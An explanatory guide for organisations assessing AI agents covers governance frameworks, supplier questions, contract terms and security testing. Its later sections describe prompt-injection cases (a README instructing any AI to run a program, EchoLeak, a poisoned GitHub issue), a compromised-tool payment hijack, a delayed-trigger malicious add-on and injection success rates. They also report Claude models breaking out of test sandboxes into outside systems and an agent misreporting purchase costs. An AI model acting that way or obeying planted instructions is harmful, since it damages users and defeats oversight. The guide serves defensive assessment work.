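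"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" contains an example that an assessor can use almost unchanged. A user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late for a refund. The model developer could have made the system more reliable, the company that built the product could have required approval, the user could have declined to let the agent make purchases, and the airline could have insisted on a person's consent, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. If a supplier can't tell the assessor who would pay for the ticket, it hasn't settled who is accountable.

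For lists of attacks, both government documents refer readers to OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend its material for threat modelling, in which a team works out how an attacker could compromise a system. IMDA cites OWASP's *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* as a more comprehensive account of threats such as memory poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts what the agent stores for later use. The same agencies that recommend OWASP for threat modelling warn that its 2025 top ten for language model applications focuses on weaknesses in the models and may miss attacks specific to agents, so it matters which list a supplier has used. OWASP's separate 2026 top ten for agentic applications is the better starting point.

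The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has proposed a framework for managing agents' identities and access. It has also published one on "zero trust" governance, an approach in which systems verify each request instead of trusting those that come from inside the network. Such material is most useful to an assessor who already knows that access is the problem and needs more detailed questions about it. (In the Singapore framework, "CSA" means the country's Cyber Security Agency, not the Cloud Security Alliance.)

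### What NIST issued in 2026

NIST published several documents on agents in 2026, but none of those below is a general checklist for adopters. They are also easy to miss in a search because they call AI agents "SI agents". Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST now writes "super intelligence", or "SI", in place of "AI" because a September executive order requires federal agencies to do so.

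NIST began its work early in the year with an initiative to promote industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. Executive Gov reported that NIST asked the public for information on threats and safeguards, and for comments on a concept paper about identity. NIST received more than 600 responses to the concept paper. On 27 October, NIST staff and a co-author from the research organisation MITRE published ten principles based partly on those responses. In summary, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and there should be a record of its actions that it can't alter. The principles are easy to turn into questions, but NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every one. It plans demonstrations and a detailed practice guide.

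The ten incident practices appeared on 16 October, almost nine months after Singapore's framework. The NSA and CISA had themselves co-written the joint guidance in May. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* wrongly calls the practices the first government effort to help designers and deployers reduce the risks of agents.

The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They centre on the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. If an attacker causes the action through prompt injection, it counts as instructed, so the joint guidance is a better choice for an adopter who is mainly worried about malicious emails. Any adopter can still use some of the advice, such as to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, and to start a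 deployment only when the organisation's leaders are satisfied with a structured risk assessment.

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the practices are for AI labs and neglect the organisations a rogue agent might reach. Parnes co-founded a security company and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the objection seems fair. One practice is for labs to coordinate with affected parties, but it includes no guidance for the victims.

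In November, NIST also released *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft vocabulary of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. It is groundwork for later standards, so it can help an assessor word questions precisely but not decide which ones to ask.

### Turning a recommendation into a question

Rewording a recommendation as a yes-or-no question usually makes a poor question. Almost any supplier will say yes to "Do you apply least privilege?", for example. An assessor can learn more by asking for a fact that would be different if the supplier had ignored the recommendation.

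| Recommendation | Weak question | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials should expire when the job is complete (Australian Signals Directorate and partners) | Do you use short-lived credentials? | Which credentials does the agent still hold an hour after it finishes a task? |
| Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary (Australian Signals Directorate and partners) | Is there human oversight? | Who can change the list of actions that need approval, and who last changed it? |
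| Organisations should define what triggers a change review (IMDA) | Do you have a change process? | When did the model last change, and which tests did you repeat? |
| Contracts should make each party's obligations clear (IMDA) | Is accountability clear? | Which clause says who pays if the agent books the wrong flight? |

An organisation can do the same with questions it asks itself. Dayos, one of the companies in the Singapore framework, wanted an agent to handle its internal IT requests. For each type of request, it asked how bad a mistake would be, whether the company could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Based on the answers, the agent handles 60 per cent of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 per cent, it diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer has to approve. People handle the remaining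 10 per cent, such as security changes, by themselves.

These questions work well because they concern a particular action and the answers determine what the agent may do. But they can produce a doubtful result. Dayos classes password resets and access requests as low-severity and fully reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, the company can reset it again, but it can't undo whatever the impostor read in the meantime. An assessor should ask whether the company can reverse the consequences as well as the action.

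Better questions will also produce more answers of "no" or "not yet", which is no reason to go back to the weak ones. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners concede that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably, so a supplier that claims to meet all of their recommendations is less believable than one that admits it doesn't meet some of them.

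### Using more than one set

Combining sets can fill gaps and correct mistakes. For example, the joint agencies recommend monitoring an agent's internal reasoning, while IMDA cautions that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. An assessor who has read both would ask for the reasoning log but wouldn't accept it as proof of why the agent did something.

Sets can also contradict each other. The Singapore framework presents a payroll agent from Terminal 3, a data privacy company, as an example of good controls on a high-stakes process. The agent's developers keep salaries and bank details in a secure environment that it can't read, and cap the total it can transfer. Read literally, the joint guidance rules out any agent that pays salaries for now. An adopter that uses both sets should decide beforehand which one prevails, or its staff will be tempted to choose the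 more lenient answer each time.

Question sets can use similar terms for different parties. For Shavit and colleagues, the "system deployer" builds and operates the product, while for IMDA the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it. A company that buys a scheduling assistant is therefore a deployer in IMDA's terms but closer to a user in Shavit and colleagues' terms. If it merges the two lists without reconciling these terms, it may send the supplier questions that the company should answer itself.

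The most obvious drawback of a long question set is the time it takes to answer. Security questionnaires often contain hundreds of repetitive questions, and suppliers have started to automate the answers. Cyber Sierra, another company in the Singapore framework, built an agent that completes such questionnaires from past answers, policy documents and a folder of evidence. The company says the agent reduced a task of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes at a financial institution in Hong Kong. During early development, the agent sometimes relied on expired documents, or on old questionnaires that had relied on them. Cyber Sierra says it corrected this by organising the documents by version and expiry date, but an adopter cannot tell whether another supplier's tool does the same. A short list of questions about a particular agent is harder to answer from stock material.

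Most adopters will probably do best with one main set and a few additions. The Singapore framework is a good choice for an ordinary business agent, and the joint guidance is a good choice for one that outsiders are likely to attack. If the agent handles personal data, the adopter should add questions from a privacy regulator. Someone with time to ask a developer only a few questions could start with Joshi's six.

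## Questions for the developer or supplier

An assessor can learn a fair amount about an agent by reading what its developer has published, and Joshi's six questions are a good guide. Joshi wrote them in April 2025, when she found the available documentation unhelpful. OpenAI and Anthropic had released system cards, which describe what a model or product can do and how the developer tested it, but she thought they included vague assurances without evidence. Other developers had published late or not at all. The assessor can then ask the supplier about anything the documents leave unanswered.

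### What the six questions ask for

Joshi begins with hacking, both of the agent and by it. A developer would have to disclose which kinds of attack the developer reliably blocks, how its defences will keep up as attackers adapt, and how it prevents users from turning the agent against other people's systems. A bank couldn't decide whether the remaining failures are acceptable from a blocking rate alone, such as the 88 per cent Anthropic reported for an early agent.

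She then asks how much agents know about users, and when and with whom they can share that information. A scheduling agent with access to email, a calendar and messages could infer a user's medical conditions or financial position. The developer should therefore disclose what the agent keeps between sessions, what it infers and what it passes to other services. OpenAI provided a delete button, but that doesn't help users who never press it. A statement of compliance with EU law wouldn't be enough either. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* explains that the Act's data rules assume a finite dataset that exists before launch, while an agent continues to collect data as it works.

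The question on user control also covers how developers ensure that an agent accurately reports what it plans to do, what it has done and why. The agent that bought eggs without asking also misreported their cost. To answer this, a developer would have to compare the agent's reports with its logs and publish how often they differ.

Joshi's fourth concern is how agents affect everyone else. They can submit forms and call services within seconds, so their combined traffic could overwhelm a website or make fraud easier. In 2025 there was no standard way to tell this traffic from human traffic. A developer can disclose how its agent identifies itself to websites and people, but Joshi accepts that deciding whether agents should carry labels, and how to enforce labelling without harming anonymity, needs wider action. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) adds that the pursuit of profit and efficiency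 could gradually make whole societies dependent on agents for public services or infrastructure. A single supplier is unlikely to have much to say about that.

The fifth question is about human-like design. Joshi asks which design choices encourage or prevent emotional relationships with agents, and whether users can adjust how human an agent seems. By September 2026, OpenAI and Meta were both promoting personal agents with names and cartoon appearances. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* reports that Matt Robb, a technology YouTuber, asked Meta's agent, Muse, to help sell some of his belongings, and it sent his home address to everyone who made an offer. Robb had expected it to check with him first, but he had chosen "allow always" instead of "allow one time". Engadget doesn't blame Muse's cartoon appearance, and nobody has shown that a plainer design would have made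 Robb more careful, but a developer could test this and publish the result.

Finally, Joshi asks what responsibilities developers have when agents cause harm. Most developers supply their agents "as-is", with no promises about how well they work. Some call an agent a "research preview" while including it in their more expensive subscriptions. A full answer would state when the developer accepts responsibility. Robb's case would be hard because the agent did what his settings allowed.

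### What developers publish

*The AI Agent Index* is the most systematic check on how far public documents answer such questions. In the first edition, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found that developers generally provided ample information about what their agents could do but limited information about safety. The latest edition, by Staufer and colleagues, covers 30 agents instead of 67 but examines each in more depth. Only 9 of its 45 fields are unchanged, so comparing the two editions can't show whether disclosure has improved.

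Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and kept 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms. They filled in the 45 fields for each agent from public information, with a cutoff date of 31 December 2025. Seven researchers each handled certain fields for all the agents, and at least one other researcher reviewed every entry. They ran no tests of their own, so a well-documented agent may still be unsafe.

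The Index has no information for 227 of its 1,350 entries. Eight fields concern safety, evaluation and impact, and 135 of their 240 entries had no public information. These fields make up less than a fifth of the Index but seem to account for more than half of its gaps.

| Public information | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A programme for reporting vulnerabilities | 18 |
| Reference to an AI safety framework | 15 |
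| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Sandboxing or similar isolation | 9 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| A system card specific to the agent | 4 |
| Safety testing by an outside party | 3 |

The last two figures are approximate. Elsewhere in the paper, Staufer and colleagues count two agent-specific system cards. They also report that 23 agents have no information on outside testing, which leaves seven, but they name only three with documented tests. One of the eight safety fields records known incidents, and a blank there may mean that there were none to disclose. Even with these caveats, an assessor who looks for safety test results for a randomly chosen agent from the Index will probably find none.

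According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, even among the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only 4 disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself. Perplexity's Comet, a browser that carries out tasks with little chance for the user to intervene, discloses none.

The Index also has evidence on Joshi's fourth question. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Seven agents publish stable technical identifiers that websites can check, while six use identifiers that resemble those of an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where they came from. Amazon objected that Perplexity's Comet did not identify itself as an agent, and has taken Perplexity to court.

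### Putting the questions to one agent

Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent for which Staufer and colleagues found information in all eight safety fields, so it should do well on Joshi's questions. The table below applies those questions to Claude Code's entry in the Index, which draws on Anthropic's product documentation, customer terms, usage policy and system card as of the end of 2025.

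| Joshi's question | What the entry records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Training and filters against malicious instructions, isolation for commands, and an outside attack benchmark. No account of which failures would be acceptable | Partly answered |
| Knowledge of users | The agent reads files and connected tools, and keeps its memory in text files. Nothing on what Anthropic retains or shares | Partly answered |
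| User control | The agent asks before it runs commands or edits files, and the user can stop it at any time. Nothing on how reliably this works | Partly answered |
| Visibility and combined effects | Anthropic labels its web traffic but publishes no fixed addresses, and forbids using Claude to impersonate people. Nothing on the effects of many agents together | Partly answered |
| Human-like design | A text interface in a terminal. Nothing on emotional attachment | Unanswered |
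| Responsibility for harm | The customer terms and usage policy, by name only. Nothing on who bears a loss | Unanswered |

The Index's entry for its best-documented agent doesn't fully answer any of the six questions, partly because the Index has no separate field for data retention or liability. A reader could probably complete the last row from Anthropic's terms, though a clear disclaimer would also count as an answer. The fifth question matters less for a coding tool than for a companion. The remaining gaps are more serious, particularly the one on reliability, because an approval point that occasionally fails is hard to distinguish from a reliable one until it fails.

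The entry also shows that system cards can be difficult to use as answers. For risks, test results and outside testing, it refers to the card for the model Claude Opus 4.5, but Claude Code can run on any Claude model, and the default depends on the customer's subscription. An assessor therefore has to find out which model the agent will use and look for that model's card. Even then, the tests may have used different tools and permissions from the ones the adopter plans to grant.

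A card for the agent itself, such as OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* from July 2025, is better. OpenAI says it added safeguards because the agent would reach more users than its predecessor and have access to a command terminal. Staufer and colleagues report that the evaluations covered compliance with usage policies, attempts to talk the model out of its rules, false statements, fairness, weapons risks, hacking and autonomy. These evaluations help answer Joshi's first question but are much less useful for her last two. An assessor should look for those answers in the product's design and terms of use.

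Newer agents raise the same problem of matching documents to products. In September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, "always-on" agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps a user connects. They run on the GPT-6 Astra model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Is Entering The Agent Field With 'Dots'* (2026). A card for Astra would be relevant to a dot, but no card for a model can cover every combination of apps users might connect.

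OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, which let users set their preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. The assessor should ask whether a custom rule changes what the dot can do or only adds to its instructions. The difference matters for rules such as never making a purchase without explicit approval, which appears in Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot*. Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet already require approval and biometric verification, but a dot can also make approved purchases with payment details the user has saved on a shop's website. The assessor should also ask whether the same verification applies to those purchases.

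### What a buyer can ask for in private

In the Index, Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 66 per cent of the safety entries for enterprise platforms, compared with 60 per cent for browser agents and 44 per cent for chat products. But businesses usually buy enterprise platforms under a contract, so they can ask for the missing information before they sign. For example, HubSpot reports that an outside company, PacketLabs, carried out a penetration test of Breeze, which means that testers tried to break into it. HubSpot hasn't published the method or the results, but a prospective customer could request the full report.

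TechTarget's *AI agents in enterprise software* lists questions for suppliers in twelve areas, from permissions and audit records to performance claims and prices. Its reasoning is that ordinary purchasing processes suit software with predefined workflows rather than agents. Some of the best questions are specific to a type of product. A company buying finance software should ask which transactions the agent can execute without human review. For a collaboration tool, it should ask whether the agent can read private channels and direct messages, and what enforces any limits on that access.

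TechTarget suggests asking whether the customer can set a strict ceiling on the agent's privileges, to limit the damage if somebody grants it too much access by mistake. This is a good question because the buyer can test the answer by asking for a trial account, setting the ceiling, and trying to exceed it. OpenAI tells its business customers' security teams to check that an agent's tasks stay within permitted bounds, so a supplier should be able to show a customer's team how to do this.

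Data separation matters because suppliers often run many customers' agents on the same infrastructure. TechTarget recommends asking how the supplier prevents one customer from reaching another's data, models or tools, and whether a busy customer can slow down other customers' agents. Keeping customers apart doesn't stop an intern's agent from reading the chief executive's files, so each agent should also be able to search only the documents it has authority to see.

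Audit records should be complete, tamper-evident and impossible to alter, and the supplier should keep them for as long as the applicable rules require. The buyer should also ask who can read and export them. If only the supplier can export them, the buyer will depend on the supplier for evidence in any dispute between them.

TechTarget advises suppliers to support security claims with architecture diagrams, outside audits, and examples of unauthorised actions that the platform prevented. The examples are weaker evidence than they look because the supplier chooses them. The buyer should ask how many attacks the testers tried, how many succeeded, and which version of the product they tested.

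The buyer has to decide some of the questions on the list, such as TechTarget's "How much human oversight should we maintain when agents perform complex tasks?" A supplier that sells the agent as a way to save labour has an interest in recommending little oversight.

### Terms to settle in the contract

A buyer also needs to know which other companies help run the agent. Most of the agents in the Index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and only AI companies in the United States and China run their own. The supplier should name the company that provides the model and any others that receive the customer's data. A business that uses agents from three suppliers may then find that all three depend on the same model, so an outage or a decline in the model's safety would affect every agent at once.

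The model may also change after the contract begins. HubSpot Breeze automatically selects among OpenAI's models, while nine of the enterprise platforms let the customer choose. Where the supplier chooses, the buyer should ask for advance notice of a new model and enough time to repeat its tests, preferably with the option to stay on the old model in the meantime. A supplier may be unable to promise this if its own model provider gives it little warning, and it helps the buyer to know that before signing.

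Whether the supplier must tell the buyer about an incident depends heavily on how the contract defines one. A contract that mentions only breaches and malfunctions would probably exclude a case like Robb's, where the agent disclosed an address with permission that the user hadn't realised he had given. The buyer should ask for notice of any action that a reasonable customer would not have expected, a deadline for that notice, and preservation of the relevant logs. It should also ask about incidents that affected other customers. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for 8 of their 30 agents, and more may come out through the courts. According to a newsletter article, *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026), California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over 80 incidents in which the state alleges a loss of control.

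Suppliers are less likely to give way on liability than on any other contract term. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include AI developers. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes agent security as a responsibility that developers, adopters and users share. This description is of little use to someone who has lost money unless the contract states each party's share.

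Existing law may not cover what an AI agent does. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* explains that tort law, which covers compensation for harm, traditionally requires a clear link between what a person intended and what happened. An agent can produce a result that nobody programmed or expected. Consumer law has a similar problem, because it assumes that a human buyer reads the disclosures before buying.

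A bill in the US Senate, the AI AGENT Act, would address part of this. Covered agents would need the user's authorisation, which must be documented, limited in scope and revocable, and would have to keep records of their actions. Senator Warner's office (2026), which is promoting the bill, says that an agent with access to a person's email and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", roughly as a trustee would. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects disputes over liability when an agent follows an ambiguous instruction or exceeds its authority because of an error. The senator's office has consumer-facing agents in mind, so a company that buys an agent for its staff can't count on the bill for protection.

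The contract should set out liability separately for at least three situations: the agent exceeds its permissions, an attacker takes control of it, or it stays within its permissions and does something nobody wanted. A supplier might reasonably accept liability for the first, share it for the second and refuse most of it for the third. If the supplier provides the agent "as-is" and refuses liability for all three, the buyer should decide which permissions to grant on the assumption that it will bear any loss itself.

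### Reasons for withholding detail

A developer can have good reasons, most obviously security, not to publish everything. A list of the attacks that get past an agent's filters would help attackers. Staufer and colleagues acknowledged a milder risk, that documenting gaps could guide attackers to vulnerable systems, and reported only information that was already public. But a developer can publish the number of attacks tried, the share that succeeded and the name of the tester without explaining how to repeat the attacks.

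Trade secrets are a better reason for withholding designs than for withholding test results. Of the 30 agents in the Index, 23 are fully closed source, and their developers may not want competitors to see how they combine models, instructions and tools. But commercial secrecy can't easily explain the large differences in what developers publish about safety. Anthropic published something in all eight safety fields for Claude Code, which is closed source, while Staufer and colleagues found information in only one field for the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI.

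Rapid change is a stronger objection, because a long system card takes time to prepare and the product may have a new model or new tools soon after the card appears. The Index acknowledges the same weakness by calling itself a snapshot. A developer could at least put a date and version number on each answer and publish a short note when one stops being true.

Confidential access solves some of these problems. A supplier can show a test report to a customer who has agreed not to share it, and the customer can then ask about the failures. But this doesn't help outsiders, including the people whose messages pass through the agent. Small customers may also lack the bargaining power to get access or the staff to understand the report.

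An independent evaluator can examine confidential material and publish a conclusion that everybody can use. Linford reports that outside evaluators are moving inside OpenAI. The AI AGENT Act would give outside assessment some legal weight by presuming that an agent certified by a recognised body complies, unless someone shows otherwise. But Staufer and colleagues point out that an evaluation's results depend on the agent's tools and autonomy, which a customer may change afterwards.

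Standard reporting would help buyers compare products and spare suppliers from answering the same question in many forms. Staufer and colleagues think that voluntary reporting has been insufficient and that structured requirements may be necessary. Yes-or-no items would be as weak in such requirements as in a questionnaire, so developers should have to report how many attacks testers tried, how many succeeded, and which model, tools and permissions the testers used.

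## Security questions

An assessor can cover most of an agent's security with five questions. What can the agent access, and under whose identity? What untrusted material can it read? Who made its tools and add-ons? What limits the damage if something fails? How did testers attack it? A supplier may pass each question to a different specialist, but the answers depend on one another. For example, a tool that looks harmless by itself can be dangerous inside an agent that approves payments.

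### How a minor tool takes over payments

A procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrates this. A fictional company's agent approves purchases and writes to suppliers by itself, and an attacker takes over a minor tool. The table shows the attack step by step.

| What happens | Fault | Question that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid delays, the company gives the agent broad access to finance, email and contracts | The agent can do more than its task requires | What can it reach? |
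| The company reviews these permissions only when it installs the agent | Nobody notices access that the agent doesn't need | What can it reach, and who last checked? |
| Other agents begin to rely on its output | They act on the output without checking it | What untrusted material can those agents read? |
| An attacker compromises the minor tool | The company paid little attention to a tool that seemed low-risk | Who made the tools? |
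| Requests from the tool lead to changed contracts and approved payments | Nothing separates the tool from the agent's other powers | What contains a failure? |
| No alert goes off, and the logs look normal | The logs name the trusted agent, not whoever was behind the request | Under whose identity does it act? |

Testers could have found the whole chain before any attacker did. They would have taken control of a copy of the tool and tried to make a payment with it.

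A compromised tool can include instructions in the results it returns, and the model may carry them out with the agent's permissions. If the tool runs in the same environment as the agent, the attacker may also be able to copy the agent's credentials. In both cases, the danger depends much more on what the agent is allowed to do than on what the tool is for.

The agent in this scenario is a confused deputy, meaning that someone with fewer rights than the agent misuses its authority. The payment system checks that the agent may approve the payment, but not who wanted it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, call this the most dangerous pattern in attacks on agents. In their version, the person with fewer rights is an outsider who exploits the user's authority through prompt injection. They want systems to track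 who authorised each action and which untrusted content influenced it.

### Reach and identity

An adopter can give an agent its own account or let it use the account of the person it works for. If the agent has its own account, a junior employee may be able to use it to reach everything the agent can access. If it uses the employee's account, it can't exceed her rights, but a malicious email could make it use any of those rights against her, and the log may not distinguish her actions from the agent's. It is safer to give the agent its own identity and check each request against both sets of permissions, so that the agent can do only what both allow. The log can then record both the agent and the person.

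In a good answer, the supplier lists every account the agent uses, what each one permits and when its credentials expire, and explains how the system checks the rights of the person making a request. "We support single sign-on" is a poor answer because it describes how people log in, not what the agent can do afterwards. The assessor should also find out whether several agents share a key. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal keys that are shared, poorly protected or never changed. A shared key also makes it hard to tell which agent acted, or to cut off one agent without stopping the others.

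To check the answer, the assessor can compare the list of permissions from the adopter's own identity system with a month of the agent's logs. Permissions the agent never used are good candidates for removal. Next, the assessor can sign in as a junior test user and ask the agent for a file that user can't open. If the agent produces the file, it is a confused deputy.

Another useful test is to withdraw a permission during a task. If the agent keeps working, it is probably relying on a permission check made at start-up. In a second scenario from the agencies, this fault lets an attacker who has taken over a scheduling component use a customer support agent's account-management functions.

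Better methods for managing agents' permissions are still in demand. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts for *AI Security Priorities*, and these experts ranked permission frameworks for agents third among AI security priorities. The ranking is evidence that experts see a gap, but not that any particular framework closes it. The paper discloses that one of its co-authors also co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents.

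### Untrusted material

Labeling a document as untrusted doesn't reliably prevent a model from obeying instructions hidden in it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list places where an attacker could put instructions, including PDFs, code comments, calendar descriptions, database records and the agent's memory. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, gives the example of a user asking a coding assistant to set up a popular software project. The project's introductory file contains an instruction for any AI that reads it to download and run a program, and the assistant may do so.

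The user doesn't have to make a mistake for such an attack to work. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, describes EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract data without any action by the user.

Outsiders write many of the documents a company holds, such as invoices, job applications and support tickets, so "It only reads company documents" is a common but usually weak answer. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) covers the AI Risk Quadrant, an independent review of 100 commercial and publicly available agents. The reviewers found that 98 had all three properties of the lethal trifecta, which include exposure to untrusted content. A supplier that says its agent reads nothing untrusted is therefore describing a rare exception and should be able to show why it is one.

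The supplier should be able to list every source the agent reads and say who can write to each one and what an instruction hidden there could make the agent do. The supplier may also say that it cleans incoming documents, for instance by converting them to plain text. Dehghantanha considers this a mature technique that removes hidden code and formatting, but it doesn't stop an attack written in ordinary sentences.

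The assessor can test each source with a harmless instruction. For example, the assessor could put an instruction in a test invoice to include the word "heron" in the agent's summary. If the word appears, anyone who can send an invoice can influence the agent. If it doesn't, this shows only that one crude attempt failed. Opening a new session afterwards, without the invoice, can show whether the agent has stored the instruction in its memory.

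### Tools and add-ons

A tool can cause harm because its maker is dishonest or because it passes along harmful text written by a stranger. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* (2026), an article on a Cisco report, describes a case of each. In the first, a fake software package imitated an email integration and silently copied outgoing messages to an attacker. In the second, somebody hid instructions in a GitHub issue, the kind of post people use to report bugs. An agent read the issue through a GitHub server for the Model Context Protocol, a common method of connecting models to tools, and leaked data from private repositories. Finding out who made the tool could have exposed the fake package but would not have prevented the GitHub leak.

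Agents also make it easier to install or choose the wrong tool. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners report that attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones, and that models more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. Some tools load new packages while they run, so they may run code that their reviewers never saw.

Careful testing can miss a malicious tool. Dehghantanha describes a calculator add-on that misuses the agent's privileges only after particular prompts, so it would give correct answers in an ordinary test. Honest developers also make dangerous mistakes. Dehghantanha cites a study of 11 frameworks for building applications on language models, which found 19 flaws that could each let an attacker run code on the machine.

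The supplier should provide an inventory with the maker, version and permissions of each component, and name the person who approves updates. A supplier that says only "all our add-ons come from our marketplace" hasn't explained who wrote them or whether anyone examined them. Much of this information should already be in a software bill of materials, a standard list of a product's components. The joint agencies advise organisations to consult this list when they buy an agent.

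On a test installation, the assessor can send an email through the agent and watch every connection it makes. This would probably have exposed the fake email package, which sent a second copy of the message. The assessor can also change the version or description of a harmless test tool and see whether the agent continues to use it without anyone's approval. Neither test would catch the calculator that delays its malicious behavior, so the adopter should also limit what each tool can do, for example by blocking a calculator's access to the network, which it doesn't need.

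### Containment

Any of these defences can fail, so the assessor needs to know how much damage a failure could cause. For agents that run code, Dehghantanha recommends a sandbox with no network access by default, a temporary workspace for each session, and limits on time and memory. An agent that sends email or pays invoices needs outside access, but the adopter can still limit the route it is supposed to use, for example with a fixed list of payees and a daily maximum.

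The supplier should be able to say what the agent can reach from inside its environment, what blocks its access to everything else, and how much an attacker could take or destroy before anyone could react. Saying that the agent runs in a secure cloud is not enough, because cloud security may keep outsiders off the supplier's machines while letting the agent reach everything on them.

The AI Risk Quadrant reviewers found that 83 per cent of suppliers' claimed defences lacked independent verification, and that isolation was among the hardest to verify, according to Help Net Security. Coding agents and agents that operate a computer had the greatest reach and the weakest defences. Good logs don't make up for weak defences. In the review, 37 per cent of the agents had good logging but poor defences, and 38 per cent could complete irreversible actions before any monitoring was likely to respond.

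If the supplier allows it, the assessor should open a command line inside the sandbox and try to reach a test server, another user's folder and the system's credential store. Asking the agent to try is a weaker test because the agent may refuse even when the route is open, and an attacker who words the request differently may still get through.

Isolation can fail even when a specialist sets it up. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the company's models reached the internet during tests and broke into the systems of three outside organisations. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in later tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, recent Claude models used files or credentials outside the sandbox in 3.1 to 39 per cent of scenarios.

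### What attack tests have found

The 88 per cent block rate that Joshi cited for an early Anthropic agent in 2025 is now mainly of historical interest. Newer agents often do much better, but their results depend heavily on the test. The figures below originate in Anthropic's 2026 system cards. The browser results without safeguards come directly from the Claude Opus 5 card, and the others come secondhand from VentureBeat's reports on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 and The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

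| Model | Test | Attack success | With extra safeguards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% | – | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, 1 attempt | 17.8% | – | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, 1 attempt | 7.03% | 2.09% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | 31.5% | – | Anthropic |
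| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 3.70% | 0% in 129 scenarios | Anthropic; The Space Lab |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | 2.0% | – | The Space Lab |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | 20.0% | – | The Space Lab |

The Gray Swan test uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that involve coding, tools and screens. It replaced an older test on which Claude models had nearly reached the maximum score. TechFeed reports that Gray Swan, a security company, developed the new test with Anthropic and the British and American government AI institutes. Outside experts therefore helped design it, but Anthropic published the comparison in which its own model did best.

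A model that resists hijacking in one setting may be easy to hijack in another. On the Gray Swan test, attacks succeeded after 15 attempts 2.6 per cent of the time on Claude Mythos 5 and 5.9 per cent on Claude Sonnet 5. In the browser without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.93 per cent for Sonnet 5. An adopter that chose a browser agent by its Gray Swan result would have picked the model that was easier to hijack in the browser.

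The zero for Opus 5 is impressive, but The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, is stronger than the data support. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, zero failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 2 per cent of scenarios. The result also depends on Anthropic's safeguards, which examine what the model reads and review risky actions before they happen. An adopter who builds an agent on the same model without them should expect a rate closer to the 3.70 per cent. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved.

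Later results are consistent with this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation, but also that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Cross reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99 per cent for robustness against direct injection and 97.13 per cent against indirect injection. The indirect score matters more for an agent that reads strangers' emails, because those emails can contain injected instructions.

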